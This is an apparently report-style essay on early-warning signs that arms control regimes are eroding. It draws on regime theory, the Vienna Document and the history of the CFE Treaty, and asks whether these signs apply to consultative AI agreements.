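# Early-warning signs that an arms control regime is weakening, and whether they can be seen in AI agreements

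## What a regime is and what its erosion looks like

Arms control is cooperation between states, usually rivals, to limit their weapons and forces or at least tell each other about them. Over time the governments come to share expectations about who will report what, who may inspect whom and how they will handle complaints. Political scientists call these shared expectations a regime. Arms control regimes often weaken for years before a government leaves, and scholars have proposed signs that might reveal the weakening early. Much of the evidence comes from Europe after the Cold War. Governments now also make agreements about artificial intelligence, including its military uses, and many of these rely on consultation and have few or no binding rules. Some of the proposed signs are hard to apply to such agreements because they consist of a state breaking a rule.

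Five agreements between the old Cold War opponents matter most here:

- In the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) of 1990, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact capped their heavy weapons in Europe at a joint total of 40,000 battle tanks, 60,000 armoured combat vehicles, 40,000 artillery pieces, 13,600 combat aircraft and 4,000 attack helicopters.
- Under the Vienna Document, which also dates from 1990, the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), now 57 in number, report on their armed forces every year, announce larger exercises and admit inspectors.
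- The parties to the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory.
- In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.
- In New START, signed in 2010, the United States and Russia limited themselves to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each.

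The CFE Treaty, the Vienna Document and the Open Skies Treaty overlap considerably, and *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* (von Arx, 2012) describes them as an interlocking web. If that is right, trouble in one may first become visible in another.

### The four parts of a regime

The political scientist Stephen Krasner gave the standard definition of a regime in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982). It consists of the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actors' expectations converge" in one area of international relations. The Vienna Document has all four, and its 1999 edition is detailed enough to illustrate each one.

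Principles are beliefs about facts, about causes and about what is right. In the OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999), the participating states recalled their duty to refrain from the threat or use of force, which is a belief about what is right. They also recorded their view that measures of openness strengthen confidence and security, which is a belief about causes and could be false.

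Norms are general standards of behaviour, which Krasner defined in terms of rights and obligations. Here, each state has an obligation to be open with the others about its forces, and a state that feels threatened by a neighbour's troop movements has a right to ask about them.

Rules turn these standards into instructions. By 15 December each year, every state with armed forces in the area reports its land units down to brigade or regiment level. The report gives each unit's headquarters location, its authorised peacetime personnel, and the number of tanks, helicopters and guns of 100 millimetres or more it holds. The state also reports any plan to add more than 1,000 troops to an active combat unit for more than 21 days. If it makes the plan after the annual report, it must notify the other states at least 42 days before the increase, unless the troops themselves get no warning.

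A state worried about another state's unusual military activity can also request an explanation, giving the reasons for its concern. The other state has 48 hours to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the requesting state may ask for a meeting, which must take place within 48 hours. Either state may then call a meeting of all the participating states, again within 48 hours. The whole process takes about a week if everyone keeps to the timetable.

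Decision-making procedures are the practices members use to make and carry out collective choices. The OSCE states, for example, negotiate changes to the Vienna Document in their Forum for Security Co-operation, adopt them by consensus, and meet yearly to review how well they have applied the document.

A regime in this sense is more than an agreement, which can be a one-off bargain, because it makes further agreements easier. Krasner borrowed an example from Robert Jervis, another political scientist, who would not call the restraint shown in the Korean War a regime. Both sides left certain sanctuaries unbombed, but each did so because restraint suited it at the time, and their behaviour changed when interests and power shifted. Members of a regime accept some short-term sacrifice because they expect the others to do the same later, even where nobody has strictly promised it. A treaty can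 therefore stay formally in force after its members have stopped expecting this of each other.

### Changing, weakening, ending

Regimes often change without weakening. Krasner counted new rules and procedures as change *within* a regime, as long as the members keep its principles and norms. The OSCE states reissued the Vienna Document in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011, and those revisions need not be signs of weakening. If the members abandon the principles and norms, the regime disappears or a different one replaces it.

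A regime weakens when its four parts no longer fit together, or when what states do departs more and more from what those parts prescribe. From here on, *erosion* means the gradual loss of a regime's influence over what its members do, whether or not the agreement formally ends. Some authors call this "decay".

Krasner's example was the protection of diplomats. Governments weaken the old rules when they bug embassies and send spies under diplomatic cover, but because they hide these practices, they leave the underlying principle unchallenged. The groups that seized American diplomats with the Iranian government's approval openly challenged the principle itself.

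Something similar happened to the Vienna Document in 2022, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). Russia suspended its participation in January, citing the pandemic, and from March, after the invasion of Ukraine, it stayed out permanently. A government that cites the pandemic to cancel an inspection still partly acknowledges that it owes the inspection. That acknowledgment is lost when it stops participating without giving an excuse.

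An agreement can end on a set date, when a party withdraws or the term expires. It can also end through disuse, usually without a clear date. In December 2025 the German Federal Foreign Office still called the Vienna Document an applicable and politically binding agreement for all 57 states, although Russia had ignored it for more than three years and Armenia and Azerbaijan applied it only in part. The document no longer works between Russia and NATO, but many of the remaining states still inspect each other, and it remains largely intact between countries such as Germany and Switzerland.

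These outcomes are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. In the 1970s, trading states wrote special treatment for poorer countries into their rules, departing from the norm of treating all trading partners alike. Industrialised countries called this a temporary exception, so for them the regime had only adjusted. Speakers for the developing countries saw a new principle of redistribution, and therefore a new regime. Krasner cited the same rules as evidence that the old regime had weakened. He conceded that such judgements cannot rest on "objective behavioral observations", since they depend on what states mean by an act and whether other states accept that meaning.

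Erosion is hard to detect early because part of it is a loss of belief in the regime, which observers cannot count the way they count missed inspections. The gap between rules and practice is the easiest part to count, but this requires a rule precise enough to compare practice against.

### Causes, symptoms and warning signs

An *indicator* is an observable sign that someone has proposed as evidence that a regime is eroding. It may be a cause of the erosion or a result of it. Ulrich Kühn (2015), in *Cooperative Arms Control in Europe (1973–2014)*, usefully treats "signs of decay" and "reasons for decay" under separate headings.

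An indicator of erosion can be a cause, a symptom or both. If one member's economy and army grow much faster than its rival's, the stronger state may come to see the old limits as unfavorable, and the shift in power is then a cause of erosion. If that state later turns inspectors away, the refusal is a symptom. Cheating is both, because it shows that the regime constrains its members less than it did and gives the other members a reason to cheat.

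Either a cause or a symptom of erosion can serve as a warning sign if it passes three tests.

1. People outside the governments concerned can observe it at the time. A secret decision that historians find in an archive thirty years later may explain everything and warn nobody.
2. It comes early. The *lead time* is the interval between the first public appearance of the sign and the suspension or end of the agreement.
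3. It is rarer in regimes that survive than in regimes that fail. A sign that appears in a regime which then survives is a *false alarm*.

The third test is easy to forget because people who study collapse mostly study regimes that collapsed. In a hypothetical set of forty regimes, ten end and thirty survive. A sign appears in nine of the ten that end, but also in fifteen of the thirty that survive. Only nine of the twenty-four regimes with the sign end, so seeing it raises the estimated risk from 25% to about 38%. If the sign had appeared in only three of the survivors, the estimated risk would be 75%.

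A stalled update is an ambiguous warning sign, as the Vienna Document shows. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, a news story about that year's edition, reports that its adoption ended an 11-year deadlock over modernising these measures. The OSCE states also undertook to reissue the document at least every five years, but they have not managed to since 2016, for which the German Federal Foreign Office blames Russia. An observer who took the stall as a sign that the regime was about to fail would have been wrong in 2010 but right in 2016, about six years before it failed.

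The observer of 2010 may also have been right, only very early. If both deadlocks belong to one long decline, the lead time is more than twenty years and there was no false alarm. We cannot tell from the evidence unless we decide beforehand how long a regime must last after a warning sign to count as having survived.

### From verified treaty to consultation

States can make firmer or looser commitments to each other, and the form they choose affects what an outsider can see.

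| Form | Example | What a government undertakes | What an outsider can look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified treaty | CFE Treaty | Legal limits on weapons, with inspections | Holdings above the limit, refused inspections, notice of withdrawal |
| Politically binding document | Vienna Document | Detailed conduct, without the force of treaty law | Late reports, unanswered questions, refused inspections |
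| Voluntary measure | Notice of manoeuvres under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 | Advance notice, as a matter of goodwill | Manoeuvres without notice |
| Consultative forum | Seminars on military doctrine | To exchange views or information | Who comes, at what rank, and what they manage to agree |

A *politically binding* commitment is one that governments have accepted but cannot enforce as treaty law. A voluntary measure is weaker still. In the 1975 *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament*, part of the Helsinki Final Act, for example, the states agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead, but this was expressly voluntary.

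The table ranks agreements by commitment, which is not the same as precision. The Vienna Document is not legally binding, but missing its 48-hour deadline for a reply is as clear a failure as exceeding a treaty's limit on tanks. For an observer, precise wording may matter more than legal status. Without a treaty, observers mainly lose the formal steps, such as ratification by parliaments and notice of withdrawal, and the public dates that come with them.

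In a consultative forum, where states exchange views or information without accepting verified limits, there may be no rule to break, but some signs of erosion remain. In February 2021 Russia's high-level delegates stayed away from the OSCE's seminar on military doctrine for the first time, according to a headline in Security and Human Rights Monitor's *2011 Vienna Document* file. The 1999 edition only encouraged states to hold such seminars, so the absence hardly counts as a breach. Eleven months later Russia suspended the whole document. This is a single case, and judging its significance would require counting similar absences in forums that did well afterwards.

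### What the consensus rule does

Many of these bodies decide by consensus, which the OSCE defines in its rules of procedure as "the absence of any objection expressed by a participating State". The practice dates from the preparatory talks in Helsinki in 1973, and the states codified it in 2006 (Liechtenstein 2013). According to the OSCE, all 57 states must accept a decision, with a few exceptions. Because silence counts as agreement, the adoption of a text shows only that no government opposed it strongly enough to block it.

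Under a consensus rule, one state can block new commitments, budgets and appointments for everybody, as well as any reform of the rule itself. Defenders reply that the rule makes states more likely to keep their promises, because no government can complain that a majority imposed the text on it. Security and Human Rights Monitor's *A Contested Consensus Rule* (2022) argues that consensus gives each state a sense of ownership and commits it to all OSCE principles, so that the others can hold it to its word.

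Consensus also shapes how a regime erodes, because a dissatisfied state can block tighter rules but cannot repeal existing ones without the others' agreement. It can only ignore them, so the old text stays in force while practice moves away from it. The signs are updates that are never adopted, conferences that end without a joint declaration, and budgets that are approved late. All three have happened at the OSCE. The group of governmental experts that discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva also works by consensus, so a failure to agree there is similarly hard to interpret. A state that blocks a text may have lost faith in the regime, or it may be bargaining hard over a rule because it expects to have to follow it.

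## Why regimes weaken: theories from 1976 to 2009

To interpret a refused inspection or a blocked text, an observer needs some idea of why states stop keeping to a regime. Political scientists proposed about ten mechanisms between 1976 and 2009. Most of these scholars focused more on how regimes begin than on how they fail, and several studied trade and money rather than weapons, so their ideas do not always fit arms control well.

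### Shifts in power

The oldest of these theories is about trade. In *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, Krasner (1976) argued that the openness of the world economy in different periods depended on whether there was a hegemon, meaning a single state much larger and more advanced than its trading partners. Open trade raises a hegemon's income and speeds up its growth for as long as its technological lead is widening. It also gives the hegemon political leverage, because a large, advanced economy loses less than its partners if trade stops, which makes its threats credible. The hegemon can use its wealth to get other states to trade openly, for instance by offering access to its home market or withholding grants from states that refuse.

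These advantages shrink if the lead shrinks. Open trade also spreads knowledge, which competitors can use to build rival industries. Eventually the leading state benefits less from the rules and has fewer resources to uphold them. In his 1982 survey of regime theory, Krasner summarised the prediction that when no single state is willing to provide the common services a regime needs, its rules become hard to uphold and it weakens.

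An outsider can check much of this from published statistics. Krasner measured power by income and by shares of world trade and investment. He measured openness by tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and how far trade was concentrated within regional blocs. Only three of his six historical periods fit the theory. Between the world wars, the United States was economically strong enough to lead, but it raised its tariffs in 1922 and 1930. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger thought that the United States was able to lead but unwilling, and that Britain was willing but lacked the means. Statistics on *relative capability* (one party's economic, military or technical means compared with another's) would have shown whether each country was able to lead, but not whether it was willing.

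Arms control treaties usually have no hegemon supporting them, so shifts in power must affect them differently. Negotiators choose limits that suit the balance of power at the time, and the limits stay the same when the balance changes. For example, the CFE Treaty set equal ceilings for two alliances, and those ceilings stayed in place after one of the alliances dissolved. Young (1982), in *Regime dynamics*, named shifts in power as one of three main pressures on regimes, alongside internal contradictions and outside forces. He expected regimes to adjust to a new balance, often gradually. But he warned that deliberate reform is risky, because governments have to give up one set of expectations before they have settled on another.

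Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) was the main reply to the theory of hegemonic decline. American dominance had declined in the 1970s, but the trade and monetary regimes that the United States had built after the war were still in place. Keohane argued that regimes tend to "evolve rather than to die" because they are harder to create than to maintain. Creating one may take a hegemon or a severe crisis. Once it exists, officials from different countries talk regularly and learn what their counterparts are likely to do, and a government that left would lose these contacts and the information they provide. Members may therefore keep the existing rules even if every one of them would prefer somewhat different rules.

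Keohane supported this with a model that the economist Oliver Williamson built for industries with few firms. In the model, a group settles at either a high or a low level of cooperation, and only a large change in conditions moves it from one to the other. A group that already cooperates will continue in conditions that would have been too poor for it to start. For the same reason, if a regime collapses, restoring the conditions it used to survive in will not be enough to bring it back.

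If Keohane is right, a power shift is an early but very imprecise sign. It may precede the end of a regime by decades, and many regimes will survive it. Another political scientist, Arthur Stein, even expected states to have more reason to cooperate as a hegemon declines, since nobody provides the common services for them any more. However, Keohane's evidence came from economic regimes, where working-level officials are in constant contact, and he noted that such contacts are often quite limited at the very top of government. Arms control between rivals depends heavily on decisions at the top, so it probably has less inertia than trade.

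### Who gains more

An agreement can also fail while it is making everyone better off. *Relative gains* are what one party gets from an agreement compared with what its rival gets. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that governments worry about relative gains because no world authority protects a state from other states, and a partner that gains more may later use the difference to threaten it. Grieco expected a state to stay out of an agreement, leave it or sharply limit its commitment if it thinks its partners are gaining more, even if its own gains are large.

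He expressed this in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is the value of the agreement to a state, V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds a gap between the two gains. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies, and higher between adversaries.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, worked through a case in which a state expects to gain 25 while its partner gains 60. The state multiplies the gap of 35 by k, which reflects its attitude to its partner, and subtracts the result from its own gain. With k = 0.7, the agreement is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, just enough for it to cooperate. If k rises to 0.8, the value falls to −3, even though the terms of the agreement and the gains are unchanged.

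Lieshout used his example to show that Grieco's verbal rule and formula can conflict. The rule requires this state to refuse immediately, because its partner gains 35 more than it does, while the formula may allow it to accept. Lieshout also pointed out that neither version accounts for what would happen without the agreement. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an alliance even if its ally gains far more. The same may be true of a lopsided arms control treaty if the alternative is an arms race. Suppose the state in the example would lose 10 without an agreement. With k = 0.9, the agreement is worth −6.5 to it, so it should still stay in.

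Unequal gains are hard to use as a warning sign because an observer who sees one side gaining more still has to estimate how much the other side minds and how bad it thinks the alternative is.

Political scientists also disagreed about how often relative gains matter. *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) is an exchange over models by Robert Powell and Duncan Snidal in which the effect of relative gains depends on circumstances. In Snidal's work, the effect fades as the number of states grows, since a state that falls behind one partner may be moving ahead of others. In Powell's, it depends on whether the use of force is a realistic option. Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. Even if Snidal was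 right, there was little reason to expect the effect to fade in the Cold War treaties, because they had either two parties or two opposing blocs, and the parties had designed them with war in mind.

Outsiders cannot measure k, but they can look for its effects. Defence ministries may start publishing comparisons of what each side gives up under a treaty, or legislators may complain that the other side got the better deal. A change in how a government officially describes its partner may be more informative, because by Grieco's logic the same gap in gains matters more once the partner has become an adversary.

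Unfairness is a separate problem from relative gains. A government worried about relative gains fears what its rival could do with any extra gains. A government that thinks an agreement is unfair objects to how the members share the benefits and burdens, even if it does not fear the other members. For example, an equal limit can seem unfair to the side that had to destroy far more weapons to reach it.

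In 2004 Andreas Hasenclever, Peter Mayer and Volker Rittberger proposed that a regime must distribute the gains from cooperation fairly to be highly robust. An unfair regime may work well in quiet times, when complying is easy. When a crisis makes complying harder, members have to make sacrifices to keep the regime going, and a member with a long-standing grievance has little reason to make them. On this view, unfairness makes a regime fragile but doesn't determine when it will break. If no crisis comes, a justified complaint about unfairness will look like a false alarm, even though the regime was fragile.

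Complaints are also easy to make, and a government that calls an agreement unfair because it wants better terms often intends to stay. A complaint is probably more informative if the government repeats it for years and rejects compromises, or if it begins to withhold something it used to provide.

### Tying one issue to another

*Issue linkage* means requiring concessions on one issue in return for progress on another. It appears in the literature both as a danger to regimes and as one of the main things that hold them together.

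Keohane explained how linking issues holds regimes together. Suppose manufacturers of nuts and bolts press their government to restrict imports. The restriction might benefit the country if nuts and bolts were all that mattered. But the government also wants other countries to buy its semiconductors, and they might retaliate by restricting those purchases. The trade regime connects the two issues, so breaking a rule on one puts the other at risk. Keohane called judging each issue in isolation "myopic self-interest", and he thought linkage gave governments their most compelling reason to look beyond it.

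Linkage can also make an agreement possible. Suppose one state would gain 3 from a limit on tanks and lose 2 from a limit on aircraft, while its neighbour would lose 2 from the tank limit and gain 3 from the aircraft limit. Neither limit alone is acceptable to both states, but a package of the two leaves each state better off by 1. Now suppose new technology raises the first state's loss on aircraft from 2 to 4. The package now leaves it worse off by 1, so it has a reason to leave. If it does, the tank limit ends too, even though nothing about tanks has changed.

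James Sebenius, who studied how negotiators add and remove issues, observed in 1983 that combining issues can prevent agreement on matters that could each have been settled alone. Michael McGinnis wrote in 1986 that some regimes that link issues withstand disturbances well, while others are brittle and may dissolve if a member adds another contentious issue. He also worried that successful cooperation could undermine these regimes by changing what members want, so that a package built around their old interests may no longer suit them.

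In 1993, Harald Müller described two ways in which linkage to other issues can damage a security regime. A dispute over another issue can spread into the regime, or members can make the regime's further development depend on talks that are already stuck. He also thought that a government that brings in an unrelated issue to increase its own gains shows that the regime's ordinary benefits no longer satisfy it.

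Müller's last point could make a good indicator because linkage of this kind is usually public. A government that wants a concession has to tell the others what it will withhold, often in a dated speech or conference document. NATO states did this when they made their ratification of a revised CFE Treaty depend on Russian troop withdrawals from Georgia and Moldova. But linkage is also normal diplomacy, so its presence alone is weak evidence that a regime is weakening. Links that members built into the original bargain may hold it together, so a more worrying sign is a demand that one member adds later on a matter the regime was never meant to settle.

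### Breaking the rules

*Non-compliance* is conduct that breaks a commitment, whether the commitment is legally or only politically binding. It seems the most obvious sign of erosion, but widespread non-compliance can give advance warning only of a regime's end, because a regime whose members widely break its rules has already weakened.

Anyone counting breaches has to take some care over which ones to include. Mark Zacher, who studied international trade in commodities, concluded in 1987 that breaches weaken a regime if they are serious, last a long time and involve its major members. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that most breaches are not deliberate, because treaty language can be ambiguous, some governments lack the staff or money to comply, and changing a country's laws and industries takes time. They thought that a regime needs only as much compliance as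 its members find acceptable. For example, an understaffed ministry that sends its annual report three weeks late breaks a rule but probably does no harm.

A regime can erode seriously without any breach. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the United States often protected its manufacturers by getting other countries to limit their exports "voluntarily". This restricted trade without directly violating the main trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Keohane compared this to hypocrisy, which at least acknowledges the rule. And before the United States broke the Bretton Woods monetary arrangements in August 1971, it had spent years following rules that restricted its freedom of action, so a count of American breaches would have given very little warning.

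The other members' response to a breach may be a better warning sign than the breach itself. According to Keohane, punishment is rare because it also hurts the state that carries it out. By 1984 members had used GATT's provisions for retaliation only once, and ineffectively. Fear of setting a bad precedent is a weak restraint too, since a government that breaks a rule bears only a small part of the damage to the system. Reputation works better because the damage falls on the violator, who will find it harder to make agreements in future. But this restraint depends on other governments seeing the breach and caring about it. If they stop complaining about violations, they may have given up on the regime or settled the matter privately.

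### Doubt, delay and other slow pressures

Scholars developed the remaining mechanisms in less detail. Several are hard to observe, and most have a harmless explanation as well as a worrying one.

**Negative expectations.** Robert Jervis pointed out in 1982 that a state is more likely to defect if it thinks the regime will fall apart, or thinks other states believe this. A state that expects the regime to last will accept larger risks and sacrifices now for later benefits. Pessimism can therefore be self-fulfilling. An observer might see officials predicting a treaty's end, or ministries paying for research on weapons the treaty prohibits. Secrecy makes the problem worse because, as Keohane noted, other states cannot easily judge how committed a secretive government is, so they value its promises less. Published warnings about a regime could also contribute to its decline if governments believe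 them.

**Protracted negotiations.** Vinod Aggarwal, who studied the rules for trade in textiles, suggested in 1985 that a regime may be decaying if its members take much longer to agree than they used to. Such delays are easy to observe because negotiations have dates. But in the 1990s, James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states bargain harder if they expect an agreement to last, because they will have to live with its terms for longer. A delay may therefore mean that states take the future agreement seriously. To tell the difference, an observer would have to look at what is causing the delay. Governments are probably still interested if they spend three years exchanging detailed drafts, but less likely to be if they spend that time failing to agree on an agenda.

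**Built-in contradictions.** Negotiators often reach agreement by accepting compromises that are not fully consistent. Young argued in 1989 that in some regimes these contradictions eventually cause serious failures and pressure for major change. The Helsinki Final Act, for instance, endorsed both the territorial integrity of states and the self-determination of peoples, which conflict whenever a region wants to secede. A careful reader can find such contradictions on the day of signature, so they can give very early warning. However, many successful agreements also contain them, because vague or inconsistent wording helped everyone to sign.

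**Success and forgetting.** Janice Stein suggested in 2003 that a regime can fade because it is no longer needed. She argued that in Europe, states tended to create a regime when certain conduct was already becoming taboo but they did not yet trust each other to respect the taboo. Once they did, the regime could fade as its members became a security community, a group of states that no longer expect to fight each other. McGinnis had described a more worrying version, in which cooperation becomes routine and loses some of its appeal because governments forget how bad things were without it. An observer would see smaller delegations and fewer inspections in either case, but might tell the two apart by checking whether the members' armed forces still plan and train to fight each other.

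**Spill-over between regimes.** A *regime complex* is a group of overlapping regimes on a related subject, with no single authority above them. Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier wrote in 2009 that a change in one institution can affect parallel institutions in ways that governments neither foresee nor control. Overlap also lets a dissatisfied state move an issue to a forum that suits it better. Other researchers found governments using one institution to escape an obligation in another, or creating new institutions to do so. Keohane had been more hopeful about overlap, arguing that a government that belongs to many regimes has to consider what it would lose in the others by breaking one. Both effects are plausible. Overlap probably discourages the first serious breach but spreads the damage further if one happens.

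### Two pressures at once

These mechanisms can interact. A regime may survive either a power shift or a loss of confidence alone, but fail if both happen together. The following example is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game theory model, can represent an arms agreement between two states. In each round, both states decide whether to comply or cheat. Each gets R if both comply and P if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets T and the other gets S. The payoffs rank T > R > P > S, so a state always does better in a single round by cheating, although both do better if both comply than if both cheat. In this version of the game, if either state ever cheats, both cheat from then on.

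Two more numbers describe how the states see the future. The first, δ, is the weight they give to the next round. If δ is 0.6, a payoff in the next round counts for 60% as much as the same payoff now. The second, p, is the chance per round, as the states fear it, that the regime collapses anyway, after which both get P in every round. Cooperation holds if

δ(1 − p) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The left side is the weight states give the agreement's future after accounting for the risk of collapse. The right side is the threshold that weight must reach, which rises as cheating becomes more tempting.

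Suppose that R = 4, P = 1, S = 0, δ = 0.6 and, at first, T = 6 and p = 0. Complying gives a state 3 more per round than it would get without the agreement. Over all rounds, with later ones counting for less, this gain is worth 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5. Cheating gives the state 5 more than it would get without the agreement, but only once, so it complies.

Now the balance of power shifts, and a successful surprise breach becomes more valuable, raising T from 6 to 7.5. Separately, the states may begin to fear that the regime has a 15% chance of collapsing each round.

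| Situation | T | p | Weight of the future, δ(1 − p) | Threshold, (T − R)/(T − P) | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Power shift only | 7.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Fear of collapse only | 6 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Both | 7.5 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.54 | No |

In the last row, complying is worth about 6.1 and cheating 6.5, so each state prefers to cheat. The power shift lowers the fear of collapse that the agreement can withstand from 33% per round to about 10%. Observers could not see this loss of resilience in the states' behaviour, because the states go on complying as before.

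Researchers who tested these two signs one at a time could easily conclude that both were useless, because each sign on its own is a false alarm and only the combination separates the regime that fails from the ones that survive. But anyone who tries enough combinations of ten signs will eventually find one that fits any set of past cases, so it would be wise to choose the combination before looking at the cases.

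The model is much simpler than real arms control. It assumes that both states have the same payoffs and never forgive a breach, though real governments often forgive one. The condition also leaves out S, the payoff for complying while the other side cheats, although fear of that outcome is one of the main reasons governments want inspections. Nobody can look up the real values of T and p.

### Strange's objection

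Susan Strange thought the whole approach was misguided. Her paper *Cave! hic dragones* (roughly "Beware, here be dragons") appeared in the same 1982 journal issue as the papers by Krasner, Young and Jervis. She named five dragons, or faults, in the study of regimes: it was a fad, it was "imprecise and woolly", its values had a built-in bias towards order at the expense of change and fairness, it exaggerated how static the world is, and it paid too much attention to states.

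These complaints rested on Strange's claim that the arrangements her colleagues called regimes were "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or perceived national interests changed. If that is right, regimes have little influence of their own. Krasner disagreed with her, but thought hers was probably the most common view among scholars of international relations. *Cave! hic dragones* proposed studying instead the overlapping bargains, economic and political, domestic and international, that decide who gets what. Following that advice would mean paying less attention to conference attendance and more to elections, budgets and the arms industry.

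Krasner (1982), in *Regimes and the limits of realism*, replied that regimes may not change as soon as power does. He compared power and regimes to tectonic plates. When states create a regime, it fits the distribution of power, so the plates exert little pressure on each other. As power shifts, pressure builds and may be released gradually or suddenly, as in an earthquake. During the delay, the old regime still affects what states do and may even affect the distribution of power. Keohane's account of why trade and monetary cooperation outlasted American dominance supports this. In a 2012 essay for E-IR, a website on international relations, Young described Krasner's position as a middle ground, in which geopolitics, population and technology are the basic drivers but regimes can still help steer events.

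Some of Strange's other objections have held up better than others. She was wrong that regime analysis was a fad. Haas (2013), in *The Enduring Relevance of International Regimes*, observed that it had become commonplace among both academics and policymakers. The article *Cave 'Cave! Hic dragones'* granted that the concept needed rebuilding, but held that Strange had underestimated its originality and exaggerated how far it tied scholars to a static world of states. Ronen Palan, a scholar in Strange's tradition, defended her, also on E-IR. He argued that the international financial system before 2007 was a regime by Krasner's definition, but that hardly anyone used regime theory to explain its breakdown in the financial crisis.

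Palan's example is a problem for regime theory, but a warning sign can be useful without explaining why a regime weakens. If Strange was right that regimes merely reflect power and interests, a sudden fall in inspections could still show that a government's interests had changed before the government admitted it. Strange's complaint about woolliness is harder to answer, because none of the theories specifies how much members' expectations must diverge before a regime counts as weak.

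## Conventional arms control in Europe, 1990 to 2011

The CFE Treaty is a useful test of these theories because dated public documents record most of the important steps in its decline. Twenty-two states signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. Russia stopped applying it in December 2007, NATO states stopped sharing data with Russia in November 2011, and Russia formally withdrew in 2023. An outsider could have followed nearly all of this as it happened by reading the treaty texts, summit documents and speeches.

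### How the treaty worked

The parties wanted to remove each side's ability to launch a surprise attack or a large offensive in Europe. They divided themselves into two groups, the 16 members of NATO and the six of the Warsaw Pact, and gave both the same ceilings for the area between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The main limits, from the FCDO's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993) (the FCDO is Britain's foreign ministry), were:

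| Weapon | Each group, in total | Each group, in active units | Each group, active units on the flanks | Any single state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 4,700 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 5,900 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | 6,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | – | – | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | – | – | 1,500 |

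States had to store ground weapons above the active-unit limit behind a fence at least 1.5 metres high with no more than three gates, and usually had to give 42 days' notice before taking them out. The limit on any single state, about a third of all the weapons in the area, mattered mainly to the Soviet Union.

The flanks were the northern and southern edges of the area, including Norway, Bulgaria, Turkey and the Soviet military districts around Leningrad and in the Caucasus. Closer to Germany, the negotiators drew nested zones, with lower limits towards the centre. The US government's *Letter of Transmittal*, archived by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the zones would thin out forces on the central front while preventing a build-up on the flanks. The Soviet Union could not simply move its tanks from East Germany to positions opposite Norway or Turkey.

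Each state declared its weapons when it signed and updated the figures every year. It had to destroy or convert its surplus within 40 months, and a quarter of it within the first 16. Foreign inspectors could watch this work, and the host had no right to refuse them. Complaints and technical questions went to the Joint Consultative Group in Vienna, where every party had a seat and, in practice, a veto.

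Two less prominent provisions caused much of the later trouble. First, the treaty defined the eastern group as the states that had signed the Warsaw Treaty of 1955, so a state that changed alliances stayed in its old group on paper. Each group's members divided its ceilings, and once these were fully allotted, one member could raise its share only if another lowered its own. Second, no party could station forces on another's territory without that state's agreement.

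### One bloc disappears

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union in December, before the treaty had entered into force. The successor states disliked accepting limits that the old regime had agreed to, according to the encyclopedia article *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty*, but by January 1992 all of them had agreed to ratify. In May they met in Tashkent and divided the Soviet Union's entitlements among the eight of them with territory in the treaty area. After Czechoslovakia split into two countries, the treaty had 30 parties.

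This was an enormous and obvious shift in power, yet the treaty's most successful years followed. The parties eliminated some 50,000 weapons within about three years. Anyone who had predicted in 1991 that a treaty between two blocs could not outlive one of them would have seemed badly wrong for more than a decade.

The early compliance may be weaker evidence of the regime's strength than it seems. Russia's economy was shrinking, and it could not have afforded to keep the old Soviet army. It gave up little that it still wanted when it destroyed surplus tanks. The flank limits were the first part of the treaty to require much of a sacrifice from Russia.

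### Chechnya and the flank limits

The Tashkent agreement left Russia with a small part of the eastern group's allowance on the flanks: 700 tanks, 580 armoured combat vehicles and 1,280 artillery pieces in active units. It could store another 600 tanks, 800 armoured vehicles and 400 artillery pieces in part of the north. The North Caucasus, which had lain behind other Soviet territory in 1990, was Russia's southern border by 1992, close to wars in Georgia and Azerbaijan.

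In 1993 Russia began asking the other parties to abolish the flank rule, arguing that it no longer suited the new situation. In December 1994 it sent its army into Chechnya, a republic in the North Caucasus that had declared independence. The treaty already exempted internal security forces' armoured carriers, but Russia was also using tanks and artillery in Chechnya. The encyclopedia article *CFE Treaty* notes that when the limits took effect in 1995, Russia kept to its overall ceilings but exceeded those for the flanks.

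*Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE* (1996), a report by the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, put Russia's holdings in the border areas at 1,897 tanks, 4,397 armoured vehicles and 2,422 artillery pieces. Even with the storage allowance added to the active-unit limits, Russia had about 45% more tanks and artillery pieces than permitted, and more than three times the permitted number of armoured vehicles.

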